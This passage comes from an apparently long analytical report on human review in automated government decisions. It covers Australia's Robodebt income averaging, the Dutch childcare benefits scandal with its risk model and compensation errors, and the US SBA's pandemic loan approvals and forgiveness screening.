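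Manthorpe was also unhappy with how the letters explained averaging. The department tested a flyer with a worked example, which his office had suggested. In the example, a woman called Susan would repay $1,015 if the department averaged her pay and $995 if she supplied her payslips. He thought this material would address his concerns, but the $20 difference in the example gave readers little idea of what had happened to people like Ms H.

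The most encouraging result in the 2019 report was a fall in the share of debts that the department later reduced or cancelled, from 16% before Glenn's report to 8% afterwards, close to the average for its other debt programs. But the agency soon found that about 70% of all the debts in the program were based wholly or partly on averages. Although many of those amounts may have been roughly right, they lacked a sound legal basis. The correction rate left out nearly all of them because it included only debts that someone had questioned.

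### The instruction of November 2019

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. On November 19 the government announced that the agency would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data without other "proof points", such as payslips or bank statements.

Eight days later the Federal Court made orders, with the government's consent, in a case Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt. The court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the money. The declaration applied to human officers as well as software, since both needed a sufficient basis for concluding that a debt existed.

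After the agency stopped using averages, it still had to identify the debts it had already based on them. Its computers had no marker for averaging, so staff had to examine the debts one by one. They began with records that showed the same income every fortnight, a strong sign of averaging, and had assessed 96% of the debts by the end of February 2020. By August they had identified 525,648 averaged debts, excluding those the agency had already cancelled. This review, which took place after the harm had occurred, was one of the largest human reviews in any of these episodes, since the program had raised roughly 750,000 debts in all.

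The agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it as based on averaged income, and even then if it thought the recipient had agreed to the averaged figure. In a 2021 report, Manthorpe argued that the agency should have paused every debt in the program on the first day, since a short delay in collecting a valid debt did far less harm than taking money without a legal basis. The agency replied that its systems could not pause these debts without also pausing others that the same people owed.

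On May 29, 2020, the government promised to refund all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel what people still owed on them. Most people affected had received their refunds or cancellations by November. The promise covered only debts raised since July 2015, so people with older averaged debts had to ask for a review. At first, the agency also told staff not to refund people whose debts a tribunal had upheld. About 1,400 people with averaged debts had gone to the tribunal, and Manthorpe urged the agency to find a way to pay them too.

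The government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. A class action settled for $1.2 billion, but that total included refunds and cancelled debts, so people received less than that in new compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a second round of litigation.

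### What the royal commission concluded about people and software

A new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported the following July and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

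The commission found that no person had meaningfully intervened when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. The department therefore sent out debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data without any review, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission considered the removal of people a key factor in the harm. The commission also described the automation as extremely rigid because the system could take only a fixed set of actions in response to the data, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

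Officers also produced bad debts when they processed cases by hand in 2015 and 2016. When the agency extended its search to debts from before the online system, and to some others it had missed, it found more than 97,000 additional averaged debts, many of which officers had calculated themselves. The officers had to follow a bad rule, just as staff in Michigan applied the same rules as MiDAS.

Still, Glenn noted that everyone who responded during the interim process spoke to an officer, who could listen to their explanation and tell them what to provide. The online system did not offer this. The software also removed the limit that staffing had placed on the number of accusations. If officers had kept doing the work, the department would have needed many more of them to reach 20,000 people a week, and it might have noticed the problem after fewer people had suffered.

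The government accepted the commission's recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023. In its *Government Response*, it promised to put people back at the center of human services, and AAP reported that it claimed to have created thousands of permanent public service jobs. That number does not show how many of the new staff examine debts. A year later, the government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed both a comprehensive policy on debt recovery and the commission's proposals for regulating automated decisions as unfinished.

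### Debt work since the refunds

The agency kept matching tax and welfare records. When the government stopped relying on averages alone, about 240,000 reviews were under way. Staff continued some of them, and about 199,000 remained open in September 2020. The agency had paused most debt work in April because of the pandemic. It gradually resumed raising debts after November 2, 2020, and collecting them in February 2021.

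The new requirement for evidence left some people unable to appeal. If staff could not get income records for someone who had disputed a debt, they could no longer use averaged income instead, and the agency told them to put the review on hold. But people could not appeal to the tribunal until the agency had finished a formal review. Manthorpe recommended that staff decide such cases on whatever other evidence they had, so that people at least received a decision they could challenge.

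He also worried that using bank statements could bring back averaging in another form. Statements show pay after tax, whereas benefits depend on pay before tax. The agency used a calculator to estimate pay before tax, and for people who had earned more than $18,200 in a year, it assumed they had paid tax evenly over the period. Statements also show when money arrived, not when the person earned it. The agency told Manthorpe it did not intend to raise debts from bank statements alone.

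The rule that a debt needs evidence was still in place in 2026. Services Australia's *Acceptable evidence for verifying income when investigating debts* requires staff to have evidence to substantiate a debt, which can include documents and what the recipient tells them or enters online. Staff can again send questionnaires to employers and request account information from banks, according to Services Australia's *Calculating Centrelink entitlements and gathering information when investigating debts*. The agency's written guidance has therefore restored the step it removed in July 2015. How much this deepens review depends on how often staff use the power, which they rarely did in 2017 and 2018.

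Staff must also check whether a debt from the Robodebt program used averaged tax data and, if so, refer it to a specialist team, according to an instruction reproduced in Services Australia's *Decision on your Freedom of Information Request* (2024). For other debts, under the instructions in Services Australia's *LEX 76259*, staff must use the best information available for each employer and each period, and may combine methods. This gives officers more discretion than the online system had, but they must also judge how good the evidence needs to be.

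Calculations based on payslips could also be unlawful. For years, staff had used income apportionment, which divided the pay on a payslip between benefit fortnights when the pay period overlapped more than one of them. An officer with good evidence of a person's pay could therefore still assign it to the wrong fortnight. A week after the royal commission reported, the head of the Department of Social Services asked Services Australia to find out how many debts relied on this method, according to the agency's *LEX 78943*.

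Services Australia now uses artificial intelligence in some of this work. In a statement that ANU Cybernetics had collected by June 2026, the agency lists compliance and fraud detection among its uses of automation and AI, a category broad enough to include machine-learning models that pick out suspicious cases. The agency also says that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision or takes the final action. This commitment does not specify how much evidence that person needs. The department's 2015 process would have met it, because an officer calculated every debt.

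## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its compensation scheme

Dutch officials also decided cases themselves in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. A computer model selected some of the families staff examined, but it could not reduce or stop anyone's benefit. Much of the harm came from the rules staff applied after opening a file. The government dropped the strictest of those rules in late 2019 and the model in 2020. It then compensated about 44,000 people, possibly including many who had not been victims.

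The Dutch state pays part of the cost of daycare for parents who work or study. Families on low incomes can receive up to 96% of the cost, and those on high incomes about a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits agency, now called Dienst Toeslagen, was part of the tax authority at the time of the scandal. It pays in advance, works out the final amount later and reclaims any excess. Poorer families receive the most, so they also had the most to repay if the agency decided they had not been entitled to the benefit.

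### Group investigations and full repayment

Between 2013 and 2019, a team known as CAF followed up tips that an intermediary was helping parents claim money improperly. The agency could then order checks on the parents involved, usually customers of a daycare organization under investigation. The team found these parents with database queries, not the risk model, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021). Parents could therefore come under suspicion because of their choice of daycare, even if nothing in their own file looked wrong.

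Staff applied the law strictly until October 2019, no matter how a file had reached them. If a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, staff could treat the whole claim as invalid, stop the benefit and demand all of it back.

In an invented example, a family's daycare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers 80%, or €12,000, and the parents pay only €2,800 of the remaining €3,000. If the agency based the benefit on the €14,800 that the daycare center received, it would reduce it to €11,840 and ask for €160 back. Under the strict reading, it could demand the full €12,000.

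According to Amnesty International, the agency also assumed, without checking, that a parent had acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence if it had labeled the parent a fraudster and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. It did not let these parents repay in installments. A €200 shortfall would put the family in the example over both limits. Michigan similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

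Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which also gave it a financial reason to demand large repayments whether or not they were owed.

### How the risk model picked cases

The agency used the risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019, for both childcare benefit and rent benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes. The Ministerie van Financiën explained the process to parliament:

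1. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose indicators that they thought might predict errors.
2. The model compared these indicators with examples of correct and incorrect applications, and calculated how much weight to give each one. It repeated this as staff added new examples, so the weights could change from month to month.
3. Before each monthly payment, it scored applications by their risk of error.
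4. The agency set aside applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those already under objection.
5. Staff received the highest-scoring applications that remained, up to the number they had time for.
6. They asked for documents and decided whether the applicant met the legal conditions.

The threshold for review therefore depended on how many staff were available, as it did at U.S. Bank. An applicant's chance of selection also depended on other applicants' scores that month.

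One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that people without it received higher risk scores, and called this racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the practice was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. A government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

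The model weighed its indicators in combination, so it is hard to establish how much nationality mattered in any one case. For example, two people registered at an address could be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the model used that number together with the number of children there. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that it could not isolate the effect of one indicator on the scores, because removing it would shift the others.

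The model's training data also reflected the agency's own severity. The first examples included cases from a register of suspected fraud, and later ones included staff decisions about people on a watch list, who had every application or change sent to an employee. If an employee rejected a whole claim over a small shortfall, the model could learn to treat similar families as high risk.

### What staff knew about the files they received

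Amnesty International describes the model as a black box that gave the employees who reviewed high-scoring files no details of the information behind the scores. Staff could not tell when nationality had raised a score, so they had no way to correct the bias in selection.

Staff could still examine the application itself. The agency later studied these manual reviews in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). From 2013 to 2019, the model sent staff nearly 93,000 applications, of which about 26,000 were for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. They left it unchanged or raised it in at least 30%, so they were not simply approving the model's selections.

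The agency compared 600 of the childcare files with 600 that it had selected only because the benefit was large. In the comparison group, staff knew why they had each file.

| What happened in the childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote to ask for information | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| The parent did not reply fully | 221 of 448 (49%) | 197 of 499 (39%) |
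| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Staff telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Staff marked the person for future manual checks | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
| The agency accepted the parent's objection or request for revision | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |

The agency handled both groups poorly. By law, it had to send a reminder and wait for the reminder's deadline to pass before it stopped a benefit. In some processes it stopped the benefit on the same day that it sent the reminder, and the files often contained no reminder. In a sample of 100 childcare benefits that staff had stopped after the model selected them, 88 parents had not fully answered the first letter, and staff had reminded only six of those 88. As in Michigan and under Robodebt, people often lost money because they had not replied, but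 in the Dutch case an employee made the decision.

These figures suggest that the hidden score was not the main reason for the harsh treatment, since staff who knew why they had a file were no gentler. One limit of the study is that agency employees coded the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. Another is that the coders recorded which steps staff had taken but did not judge whether the decisions were right. The high success rate of objections suggests that many decisions were wrong, but only a small minority of people objected.

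Dutch staff carried out human review, since they examined individual cases and could change the result. Their review was shallow because they often decided without the parent's evidence, and strict rules left them little authority to respond proportionately to small mistakes. An explanation of the score would have helped them notice discrimination, but it would not have prevented the €12,000 demand on the family in the example.

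The model also played a smaller part in the scandal than its notoriety suggests. By January 2024, the government had recognized as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected. That is about one in eight of the 44,000 people the government eventually compensated, though it recognized some of them after that date. In the comparison of childcare files, the government had recognized 29% of the people in each group as victims, excluding files the agency had chosen because the parent was a recognized victim.

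Amnesty International gives a harsher account of the process than the agency's 2024 study. Amnesty reports that selection immediately suspended payments. According to the study, only new applicants had to wait, while people who had asked for a change kept receiving their old amount. Amnesty also found that officials refused to tell parents what evidence was missing, but the agency's coders judged that 98% of the letters in the model's childcare sample clearly stated what staff needed. The accounts may differ partly because Amnesty relied on a 2017 investigation by the National Ombudsman into the treatment of 232 families, and the worst practices may have been concentrated in such cases.

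### The end of the old rules

Staff stopped applying the strict reading after October 2019, and the agency ran the model for the last time that November. Its managers abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law.

A parliamentary committee investigated the scandal in the second half of 2020 and concluded in December that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services followed. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also found that the agency had built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, but in practice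 treated the risk of error and the risk of fraud as the same thing.

Ending full repayment gave reviewers the authority to respond in proportion to a parent's mistake. The agency also stopped using the letter that combined a reminder with an immediate stop to benefits. It deleted every marker for manual checks that was more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding new ones. These last two changes reduced human review, which helped the people affected because every check had put them at risk of losing their income.

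The agency also made fewer checks after it abandoned the model. Internal notes published with the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025) show that random samples became the agency's only way to check rent benefit while it was still paying advances. Errors that staff would once have found early could now go unnoticed until the final calculation, when the tenant might have to repay a year's worth of excess payments.

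### Compensation for parents

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected several thousand, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). It set up a separate organization, UHT, which gave parents a personal case handler and assessed each claim individually. Parents could receive compensation if they had suffered from the strict rules or from institutional bias, meaning the agency had treated them as suspects from the start.

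Individual assessment was slow, and many more parents applied than the government had expected. In January 2021 the government announced a fixed payment of €30,000, which parents could receive after a lighter first test. A full assessment came later and could lead to more compensation. By June 2021, about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received at least the fixed sum. The newspaper NRC had already reported that the quick payments were delaying the rest of the operation. Amnesty International objected that the fixed sum ignored individual circumstances and offered no effective redress for discrimination.

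About 69,600 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. UHT has since completed nearly all the full assessments, and has recognized and paid about 44,000 people, 63% of applicants. The fixed payments alone come to at least €1.3 billion. Some parents are still seeking compensation for further damage. At the end of 2025, more than five years after the government promised to put things right, a new online route for these claims had about 400 registrations, and only 48 parents had submitted a statement of their losses.

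### The missing stop letters

In June 2026, NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients had not been victims. Its sources were seven people closely involved in the assessments, along with internal emails and memos. If these sources are right, about 45% of the recipients were wrongly paid, at a cost of at least €600 million.

The dispute is about one criterion, whether a parent had received a "stop letter". The agency was supposed to send this letter before it stopped a benefit, so that the parent could respond. The government decided that stopping a benefit without the letter showed bias against the parent, so UHT recognized parents as victims if they had not received one. According to NL Times, officials warned from the start that many parents recognized on this basis had in fact received stop letters and earlier messages. The agency had records of the letters, but the state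 secretaries responsible for the operation did not allow UHT's staff to use them. Without examining the records, officials assumed that they were incomplete or irrelevant, or that using them would not suit an operation meant to make up for years of distrust. Early in 2026, the government's audit service confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said nobody could reach a well-founded figure without reassessing every file. Because the letter records were widely assumed to be incomplete, it said, the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not ask for the money back and that the wrongful payments had delayed help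 for real victims.

The figure of 20,000 is an estimate by insiders, and a record of a letter does not prove that a parent was treated fairly. In the agency's 2024 study, most parents who failed to reply fully had no reminder in their file, and some reminders arrived after the benefit had already stopped. But if the letter records include letters missing from the files, the study undercounted them. Some parents who received a stop letter may also have had to repay everything over a small error, making them victims for a different reason. These groups can be separated only by checking individual files.

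Even so, courts have begun to find individual mistakes. The district court of Midden-Nederland concluded that a family that had received almost €700,000 was, in hindsight, not a victim of the scandal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

Weak review thus led the compensation scheme to make wrongful payments, just as it had earlier led the benefits agency to make wrongful accusations. UHT's staff examined individual claims and had the authority to refuse them, but their superiors withheld the best evidence on the point that decided many cases. The government had good reason to lean toward parents, because turning away a real victim a second time would be cruel and a parent can hardly prove that a letter never came. But it could have checked the records and still given parents the benefit of the doubt where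 these were unclear. According to NRC's sources, politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

Some members of parliament now want stricter checks. In September 2026, Ceulemans (2026) proposed immediately ending all compensation and support that the government gives without first checking the claim (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*).

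### The return of risk selection

The benefits agency began using a new selection model for rent benefit on June 1, 2025. Like the old model, it picks out applications that may be wrong and sends them to staff, but it uses fixed rules and does not learn from past cases. Palmen (2025), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, told parliament that the model selects an application if the applicant owns the home, or if someone with a relationship to the applicant lives at the same address but is missing from the application. Both criteria follow from the conditions for receiving rent benefit, because owners have no right to it and a partner's income can change the amount.

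The agency had tested the model twice. In 2021, staff handled 150 applications that the model had selected. They could see which indicator had applied and explain it to the tenant, which both sides appreciated. Tenants also valued being able to talk to someone by telephone. But the conversations took time, and the agency kept paying in the meantime, so anyone who turned out to be ineligible had more to repay.

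The second test covered 2,400 cases over seven months. The agency selected two thirds of the cases using nine criteria and the rest at random, which let it compare the two groups. Halfway through, it found that people without Dutch nationality made up 24% of those selected by the criteria but 14% of all recipients. The model did not use nationality, so some of the criteria must have applied more often to people without Dutch nationality. As a precaution, the agency delayed the final decision for everyone in the test so that it could still undo corrections.

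After the test, the agency kept only the two criteria that led to corrections more often than random selection and showed no unexpected bias, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. It was still evaluating two others, both based on large differences in reported rent, and may add them later. It also still draws random cases alongside the model to detect whether the criteria stop working or start to affect one group unfairly, and the old model had no such check for bias.

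Regulators and the agency now require human review of selected cases. In October 2024, the data protection authority advised that an agency without a specific law may select cases automatically only if a person meaningfully handles them before any consequences follow, according to the government's written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. A motion in the Tweede Kamer lists the authority's other conditions, including regular checks for discrimination and enough openness for people to know about the selection. In its *Visie op algoritmische systemen*, Dienst Toeslagen promises that a person will take part in every individual decision in targeted checks, that these checks will not use self-learning models, and that it will base its supervision on random samples.

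These promises do not cover ordinary applications. The agency's main system processes a benefit automatically if the data are complete and nothing needs further investigation, and only the remaining cases go to staff. The agency handles about 55 million changes a year and considers it impossible to examine them all by hand. In 2026 it expects to pay about €22 billion to more than 6 million households, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

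For rent benefit, the Dutch reversal has brought closer attention to each selected case, but probably to fewer cases. The old model sent staff about 67,000 applications over 80 months, or roughly 840 a month. In the second test of its successor, staff handled about 340 a month, including randomly selected ones, though the agency may have increased the number since.

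## United States pandemic loans: approval without review and what followed

In the spring of 2020, the U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their bank loans, cut human review to pay people faster. This led to wrongful payments, whereas the Dutch scandal began with wrongful accusations. The SBA started sending more cases back to its staff that August, after it had approved most of its disaster loans. In 2023 it began using software to decide who was eligible for its ordinary business loans, and cited the lessons of the pandemic as a reason.

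### Disaster loans approved in batches

Economic injury disaster loans (EIDL) go directly from the Small Business Administration (SBA) to businesses that a disaster has harmed. Before the pandemic, the agency handled about 65,000 applications a year, and two employees had to review and approve each loan. According to *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, SBA officials considered tax records their main protection against fraud. In March 2020, Congress expanded the program but restricted the agency's use of those records. Between March 31 and April 10, the SBA received 4.5 million applications.

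The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of a House of Representatives panel, sets out how the agency handled them:

1. A contractor's system compared each application with commercial data on identity, credit and bank accounts. This took less than a second.
2. The system recommended that the SBA approve the application, decline it or review it manually.
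3. If the system had raised serious fraud alerts, a loan officer looked at the application and a team leader made the final decision.
4. If it had not, the application went straight to a team leader, who approved it together with others in a batch of 25 to 50.

The contractor had planned for staff to examine applications one at a time. The SBA asked it to add the batch function, at first for up to 500 applications. An SBA manager told the subcommittee's staff that team leaders could not open the individual files in a batch. In practice, the software had made the decision, although a person still gave the approval.

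Some applications went into batches despite warnings. The SBA told the contractor to allow up to two warnings that the agency considered minor, such as a telephone number with no connection to the business or a registration that the system could not confirm. One SBA employee recalled that batches contained no applications with warnings. The written instructions and the contractor contradict this, as does the SBA's inspector general, who independently audits and investigates the agency from within.

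The Select Subcommittee estimated that as many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million approved applications received no review. This is an upper limit because it includes every approved application that the system had sent straight to a team leader by June 2021, although the SBA stopped approving applications in batches in August 2020. The agency approved about 500,000 loans between then and June 2021. Even if all of them were among the 1.6 million, at least 1.1 million applications went straight to team leaders while batch approval was in use.

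The volume of applications partly explains the lack of review. The SBA expected officers to complete four reviews an hour. At that pace, the 4.5 million early applications would have taken more than 1.1 million hours, and the agency started with fewer than 1,600 relevant staff. Reviewing them all would have taken at least four months of full-time work, and many applicants might have gone out of business while they waited. The Select Subcommittee accepted that automated checks could be defensible in these conditions, but it objected to the agency putting applications with fraud warnings into batches that nobody examined.

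The agency could also have reviewed more applications as it hired. Reviewing all 1.6 million at 15 minutes each would have taken 400,000 hours, or about 460 people working full time for the first five months. The SBA eventually expanded its processing staff to more than 8,000. Money was not the main obstacle. The agency paid its contractor about $41 for each automated recommendation, enough to cover a reviewer who cost $164 an hour and handled four applications in that time.

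Reviewing more applications would have done little good under officers' initial instructions. Under the SBA's guide of May 15, 2020, they had to approve applications that had failed online identity verification or in which the applicant's details did not match, including when records listed the person as dead. From June 12, officers had to ask for government identification in these cases, but by then the agency had approved more than 1.3 million loans worth over $90 billion. Many officers were new, and one told the subcommittee's staff that the hours-long training sessions rarely mentioned fraud.

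Officers did stop many applications. The SBA approved fewer than half of those that the system recommended for manual review, compared with nearly all of those it sent directly to team leaders. The flagged applications were presumably worse to begin with, so this difference does not measure how well the officers worked.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

In the larger Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), banks and other private lenders made the loans, and the SBA guaranteed them in full. If a borrower spent the money on wages, rent and other permitted costs, the government forgave the loan and paid the lender. The program opened on April 3, 2020, a week after Congress created it. By August, 5,460 lenders had approved about 5.2 million loans worth $525 billion.

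Borrowers certified that they were eligible, and the SBA relied mainly on lenders to review these certifications. Lenders also had to follow rules against money laundering, but the law protected them from loss if a borrower had broken the program's rules. This protection and the full guarantee gave lenders little financial reason to question an application. Lenders also earned about $46 billion in fees for making the loans, according to a June 2023 SBA report. By comparison, Congress gave the agency $1.5 billion to administer this and other pandemic programs.

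The SBA itself checked only for duplicate applications in 2020, and did not always catch those. According to the SBA inspector general's report *SBA's Paycheck Protection Program Loan Review Processes* (2022), lenders paid 4,260 borrowers more than once. The agency had chosen to do most of its fraud and eligibility checks at the forgiveness stage, after borrowers had been paid. It could still find ineligible borrowers before forgiving their loans, but only if it carried out those later checks.

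### The checks that came back

The SBA restored its checks over about a year, as the table shows. It draws on the GAO audit and the Select Subcommittee's report.

| Date | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | EIDL | Officers had to ask for government identification after a failed identity check |
| August 2020 | EIDL | Staff began reviewing every application, and batch approval ended |
| August 2020 | PPP | The agency began screening loans that lenders had already paid out |
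| January 2021 | PPP | Software applied 19 fraud rules before a lender could pay a new loan |
| Early 2021 | EIDL | Officers had to resolve every fraud alert before approval |
| April 2021 | EIDL | The agency began checking tax transcripts and the Treasury's list of people and firms that should not receive federal money |
| Summer 2021 | EIDL | A new tool checked applicants' criminal history |

For disaster loans, this was a clear reversal. Reviewers began checking every application, and they had better evidence once Congress lifted the restriction on tax records. By April 2021, they also had to telephone applicants who had failed an identity check and ask for personal details. In the PPP, the main change was automated. Software flagged applications, and a warning stopped the loan until the lender or the SBA had resolved it, so people reviewed only the flagged applications.

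Both changes came late. GAO calculated that the SBA had approved about 97% of its disaster loans and paid out 55% of the money before all the controls on those loans were in place in mid-2021. By January 2021, the PPP had approved 44% of its loans and 66% of its money. The SBA could rescreen the old PPP loans, but it could not check the old disaster loans against tax records because it had never asked those borrowers for permission.

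### What the prosecutions show

The Select Subcommittee found that 98% of federal prosecutions for EIDL fraud up to May 2022 involved applications made before the change of president in January 2021. It said the likely reason was the Biden administration's stronger checks. There are three problems with using this figure as evidence that the new checks worked.

By August 2020, the SBA had approved 3.3 million of its eventual 3.9 million disaster loans, or 85%. If fraud had been equally common throughout, and prosecutors had charged it equally often, about 99 of the 117 prosecutions would have concerned the first five months of the program and about 18 would have concerned later applications. The actual numbers were 111 and 6. Fraud may therefore have fallen, but by much less than the 98% figure suggests.

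The agency approved more than $179 billion in loans, grants and loan increases after February 2021, close to half of the program's total. That makes the early period look worse, but loan increases went to businesses that already had loans, so the later money brought in fewer new applicants than the amount suggests.

Prosecution delay could explain the rest of the gap. Prosecutors had at least 21 months to bring charges over applications from the first five months, but much less time for those from late 2021, because the subcommittee's data end in the same month as the program. If unfinished investigations had reduced the charging rate for later fraud to a third of the earlier rate, the data would show the same 6 cases. Prosecutors are still bringing cases over pandemic loans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026) reports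 actions against more than 160 defendants between June 12 and September 1, 2026, in a campaign against PPP fraud.

Democratic staff compared two presidencies, but the Trump administration had ended batch approval five months before it left office. The summary of the staff report credits the Biden administration with requiring identification after a failed identity check, although the report's notes date that rule to June 2020. About four of the 117 prosecutions concerned applications from the last months of the Trump administration, and about two concerned later applications. So if better review reduced fraud, much of the improvement probably came with the changes of summer 2020.

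The SBA's estimate is somewhat better evidence, because it counts suspected fraud the agency identified and does not depend on prosecutors. The agency estimated in 2023 that $36 billion of its pandemic aid had probably gone to fraudsters, 86% of it in the first nine months. It had distributed about $742 billion in the first wave of aid and $455 billion in the second, which implies fraud rates of about 4.2% and 1.1%.

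The Biden administration was judging its own work, however, and its checks were less likely to detect the kinds of fraud they had already missed. The second wave also included programs for restaurants and theaters, which had checks from the start and estimated fraud rates below 1%. The inspector general put potential fraud in EIDL and the PPP at more than $200 billion, several times the SBA's figure. The inspector general counted loans with signs of fraud, while the SBA counted only what it still considered likely fraud after review.

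Auditors found gaps in the new checks. The inspector general examined ten EIDL payments that the SBA had approved after it began using tax transcripts, and found that the agency should not have approved four of them. In one case GAO describes, the system flagged an applicant in December 2021, partly because the agency could not find the necessary tax transcripts. Staff had the authority to refuse the application, but they accepted false evidence and resolved the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more documents. The SBA then paid $346,600 to the applicant, who was a fraudster.

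The PPP's new screening had a similar weakness because it did not check for forged documents. In April 2021 a man serving a prison sentence obtained two loans totaling about $41,000 for a business that did not exist, and the SBA later forgave both.

### Forgiveness and the clearing of flags

The SBA was supposed to check the loans it had let through in 2020 at the forgiveness stage. Starting that August, software screened all 5.2 million of them and marked about 1.96 million with hold codes, which flag possible problems such as a business that seemed inactive or an owner with a criminal record. The agency was supposed to resolve these codes before it forgave the loans.

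SBA OIG describes several levels of review. Contractors would examine loans with unresolved codes, research the borrower and ask for documents. They could recommend no further action, in which case the SBA usually forgave the loan without examining it again. If they found a problem, SBA staff reviewed the file themselves. Staff would also review a random sample of loans and every loan of $2 million or more.

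The SBA eventually resolved about 1.7 million of the 1.96 million flagged loans, or 87%, without a manual review. It used the results of completed reviews to identify groups of loans that seemed unlikely to break the rules. It could, for example, clear a loan of $150,000 or less if the loan had few codes and none related to fraud. A contractor then trained a machine-learning model on 20,000 completed manual reviews to find more loans to clear. By May 2021, the SBA had forgiven about 3.1 million loans, more than 99% of them after only an automated review.

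The agency had reasons for this. It had to pay lenders within 90 days of their forgiveness decisions, and the flags were often poor evidence. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported in *The Great Pandemic Swindle* that more than 550,000 of them concerned possible criminal records. The first rule on criminal records had excluded many business owners whose charges or convictions had nothing to do with fraud, until a court struck it down and the government narrowed it. A business with an unresolved flag also could not get a second PPP loan. If the SBA had kept every flag until someone examined it, many honest businesses would have waited for months.

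The timing of the SBA's flag closures suggests that this pressure mattered. POGO obtained data on 4.3 million flags and found that the SBA had closed about 950,000 of them on December 8, 2020, and nearly 1.8 million on January 6, 2021. Second-round lending began later that month.

Clearing cases on the basis of 20,000 manual reviews is more careful than raising a threshold to fit the number of staff, as U.S. Bank did. But the SBA accepted its contractor's reviews without checking them, according to an auditor whose findings POGO reported. GAO also found that the contractor had used the model to recommend forgiving about 92,000 loans without manual review, even though they had fraud-related flags. These loans received no further review, so nobody was going to notice if the model was wrong about some of them.

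The SBA also kept poor records of its use of the model. In 2023 it promoted the model as the "first of its kind artificial intelligence", but officials later told GAO that the agency had never used AI. The SBA also left the model out of the inventory that federal agencies had to publish.

### The largest loans

The Treasury promised in 2020 that the government would review every loan of $2 million or more. POGO found that the SBA closed 99.1% of the flags for large loans on January 16, 2021, and inferred that some of these loans did not get the full review. The date is weak evidence for that, because SBA staff only began reviewing large loans four days later, and the policy of reviewing all of them continued until June.

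These reviews were slow. By May 2021 the agency had paid forgiveness on only 813 large loans, and it had missed the 90-day deadline for 799 of them. Another 16,839 were waiting. In June it went from reviewing every large loan to reviewing only a random sample and those with unresolved hold codes. It also stopped asking large borrowers to show that they had needed the money.

The SBA argued that most borrowers whose reviews were complete had acted in good faith, and that the change would let it concentrate on fraud. The good-faith finding is some evidence for reviewing fewer loans, and a random sample can show whether the remaining loans are sound. But it does not give an error rate, and the 813 completed reviews covered under 5% of the large loans that had reached this stage. The missed deadlines were at least as important to the decision. The inspector general's office warned that some loans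 would now be reviewed only after forgiveness, when the government would have to recover the money from the borrower.

### Reviews that could not end in a refusal

In July 2021, the Small Business Administration (SBA) created hold code 70 for Paycheck Protection Program loans that it had already forgiven but later suspected were ineligible. In May 2024, 37,938 forgiven loans worth $4.6 billion still had this code, according to the SBA inspector general's report *SBA's Actions to Address Forgiven PPP Loans Subsequently Flagged as Potentially Ineligible* (2025).

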